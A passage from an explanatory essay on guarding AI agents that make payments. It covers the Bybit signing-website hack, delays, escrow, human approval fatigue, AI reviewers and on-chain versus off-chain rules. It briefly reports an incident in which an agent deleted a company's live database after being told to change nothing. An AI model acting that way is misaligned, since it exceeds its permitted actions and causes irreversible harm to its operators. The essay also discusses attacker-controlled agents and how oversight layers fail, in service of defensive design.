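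1. The attackers replaced a file on the website that the signers used to review transactions. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes investigators who date this to 15:29 UTC on February 19.
2. The altered file waited for Bybit's next transaction, which came at 14:13 on February 21.
3. The website showed the signers a routine transaction, but the data they signed changed the address of the code that controlled the account.
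4. The account began running the attackers' code, which let them take the money.

The contract received the valid signatures it required. DL News reports that one of the investigations found no vulnerabilities in Safe's contracts. A signature proves that someone used a key to sign certain data, but not that the person knew what the data would do. Having three signers gave little extra protection because they all relied on the same website. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) also blames "blind signing", in which the signer can't read the transaction's real contents.

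A readable preview helps if it comes from a trustworthy source. *ChainClaw* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework that simulates each transaction, applies fixed rules, asks a language model to assess unclear cases, and explains the transaction in plain language before requesting a signature. But if an attacker controls the software that produces the explanation, the preview can be false, as it was at Bybit. A second device, running software from another supplier, should decode the transaction independently.

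People also approve dangerous requests that they could have understood. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for its own AI reviewer. Still, real users approved 97 percent of the company's permission prompts.

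The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. The two kinds of request aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that people look more carefully when they have a real choice. The manager might therefore do better with one weekly list of proposed payments and their invoices than with 30 separate confirmation buttons.

### What a delay buys

A contract can also record a payment request, wait, and release the money only if nobody cancels. Waiting adds no information by itself, but it gives someone time to find the mistake. Suppose errors in invoices come to light at random, three days after the request on average. A delay of *D* days then catches a share of

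1 − e^(−*D*/3)

of them, which is 28 percent for one day and 90 percent for seven. If nobody reads the pending requests, the share is zero however long the contract waits.

A 24-hour delay on code changes could have helped Bybit. The new code address would have been visible on the blockchain before it took effect, and monitoring software that didn't depend on Safe's website could have raised an alarm. But the altered file had been in place for almost 47 hours without anyone stopping it, so the delay would have helped only if someone had been checking the right data.

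The power to cancel also has to be separate from the power to request. If a thief's key can shorten the delay, the delay is useless. If the same key can cancel other people's requests, the thief can stop the manager from repairing the account.

Delays don't suit actions that lose value by waiting. A courier at the side door won't wait 24 hours, and a trade that made sense at noon may lose money by evening. Delays work well for invoices, which usually allow weeks to pay, and for changes to the agent's own limits, which are rarely urgent.

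Escrow also postpones the decision, but it shows the supplier that the money is there. Someone must still decide whether the cleaners' work was good enough. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* notes that a contract can enforce the conditions of an escrow but can't determine whether a purchased data service delivered anything of value. If the manager decides alone, the cleaning company risks being unfairly denied payment. The two sides may need an arbitrator, whose judgment both would have to trust.

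### A thousand proposals

An invented example shows how the layers work together. The building agent proposes 1,000 payments that pass the contract's limits, and 20 of them are wrong in context. An AI reviewer catches 90 percent of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest:

- wrong payments escalated: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- correct payments escalated: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- wrong payments passed: 20 − 18 = 2

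The manager examines 67 payments instead of 1,000. If the manager judges them all correctly, only two mistakes remain, and the contract's limit of 500 dollars per payment caps their total cost at 1,000 dollars.

The same calculation with error rates measured on coding agents gives a wide range of results. The rates may not carry over to payments, but they show how much depends on the reviewer:

| Source of the error rates | Wrong payments caught | False alarms | Escalated | Wrong payments passed | Most they can cost |
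|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 67 | 2 | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, its own staff's agents | 83% | 0.4% | 21 | 3.4 | $1,700 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, rules missing | 33% | 42% | 418 | 13.4 | $6,700 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, rules stated | 92% | 2% | 38 | 1.6 | $800 |

The manager's attention matters as much as the reviewer's accuracy. If the manager in the invented example noticed only 13.6 percent of the wrong payments, the same detection rate as the testers in Anthropic's study, about 16 of the 18 escalated mistakes would go through. Together with the two that the reviewer missed, they could cost the building up to about 8,800 dollars, compared with a maximum of 10,000 without a reviewer or a manager.

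These caps assume that the 20 mistakes are accidents. If an attacker controlled the agent and could also get approvals, they could make more than 20 bad payments, and the office contract's limit of 30,000 dollars over 30 days would cap the loss. The side door has no similar cap, because a contract can limit how often the agent opens it but not what an intruder does inside.

### Which rules belong on the blockchain

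*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still apply if the software directing the agent misbehaves. These limits include spending caps, approved recipients, time windows and the right to revoke a key. Interpretation would stay off the blockchain, where a program or a person can read a mandate, consider the circumstances and decide when to escalate. Hui Gong argues that on-chain rules are visible and enforceable but can be rigid, expensive and too public for a company's internal policies. The paper is a design argument and reports no experiment.

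*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) supports this division. It distinguishes strict rules, which have a precise meaning, from fuzzy rules, which need interpretation. It also distinguishes hard mechanisms, which apply a rule the same way each time, from soft ones, such as language models, which may fail. Often only a soft mechanism is available for a fuzzy rule, but using one for a strict rule is an avoidable mistake. An example is writing "never pay more than 500 dollars" in the agent's instructions and hoping that it complies. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which an agent deleted a company's live database after being told to change nothing.

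For the office building, the division might look like this:

| Rule | Who applies it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| At most 500 dollars per payment and 1,000 per day | Policy contract | The request and a running total |
| No payment based on an email unless the manager approved it | Off-chain rule engine | The agent's history |
| The invoice must match the order | AI reviewer | Both documents |
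| Withhold payment until the company repairs the window | Manager | Knowledge that may not be written down |
| Lock the storeroom only if it is empty | Lock controller | A current sensor reading |

The first row may not need a blockchain. FORGE, ActGov and the Open Agent Passport achieved the results described here without one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and organizes its recommendations around ordinary enforcement points, which are programs that check each tool call before it reaches the tool. One of the main gaps it identifies is in limiting the combined effect of many actions. A policy contract can do this well for payments from one account, but a running total in an ordinary database would work too.

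Moving money to a blockchain so that a contract can guard it also adds risk. A bank may be able to stop or reverse a mistaken transfer, while Bybit's loss shows how much a company can lose through a single approved blockchain transaction. A manager who already pays suppliers from a bank account would probably do better to ask the bank for a daily limit and a list of approved recipients, and to run the other checks on a server that doesn't hold the bank password.

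If the building already pays in stablecoins, a smart account can enforce the limits even if an attacker takes over the rule engine, the AI reviewer and the agent, as long as none of them holds a key that can change the limits.
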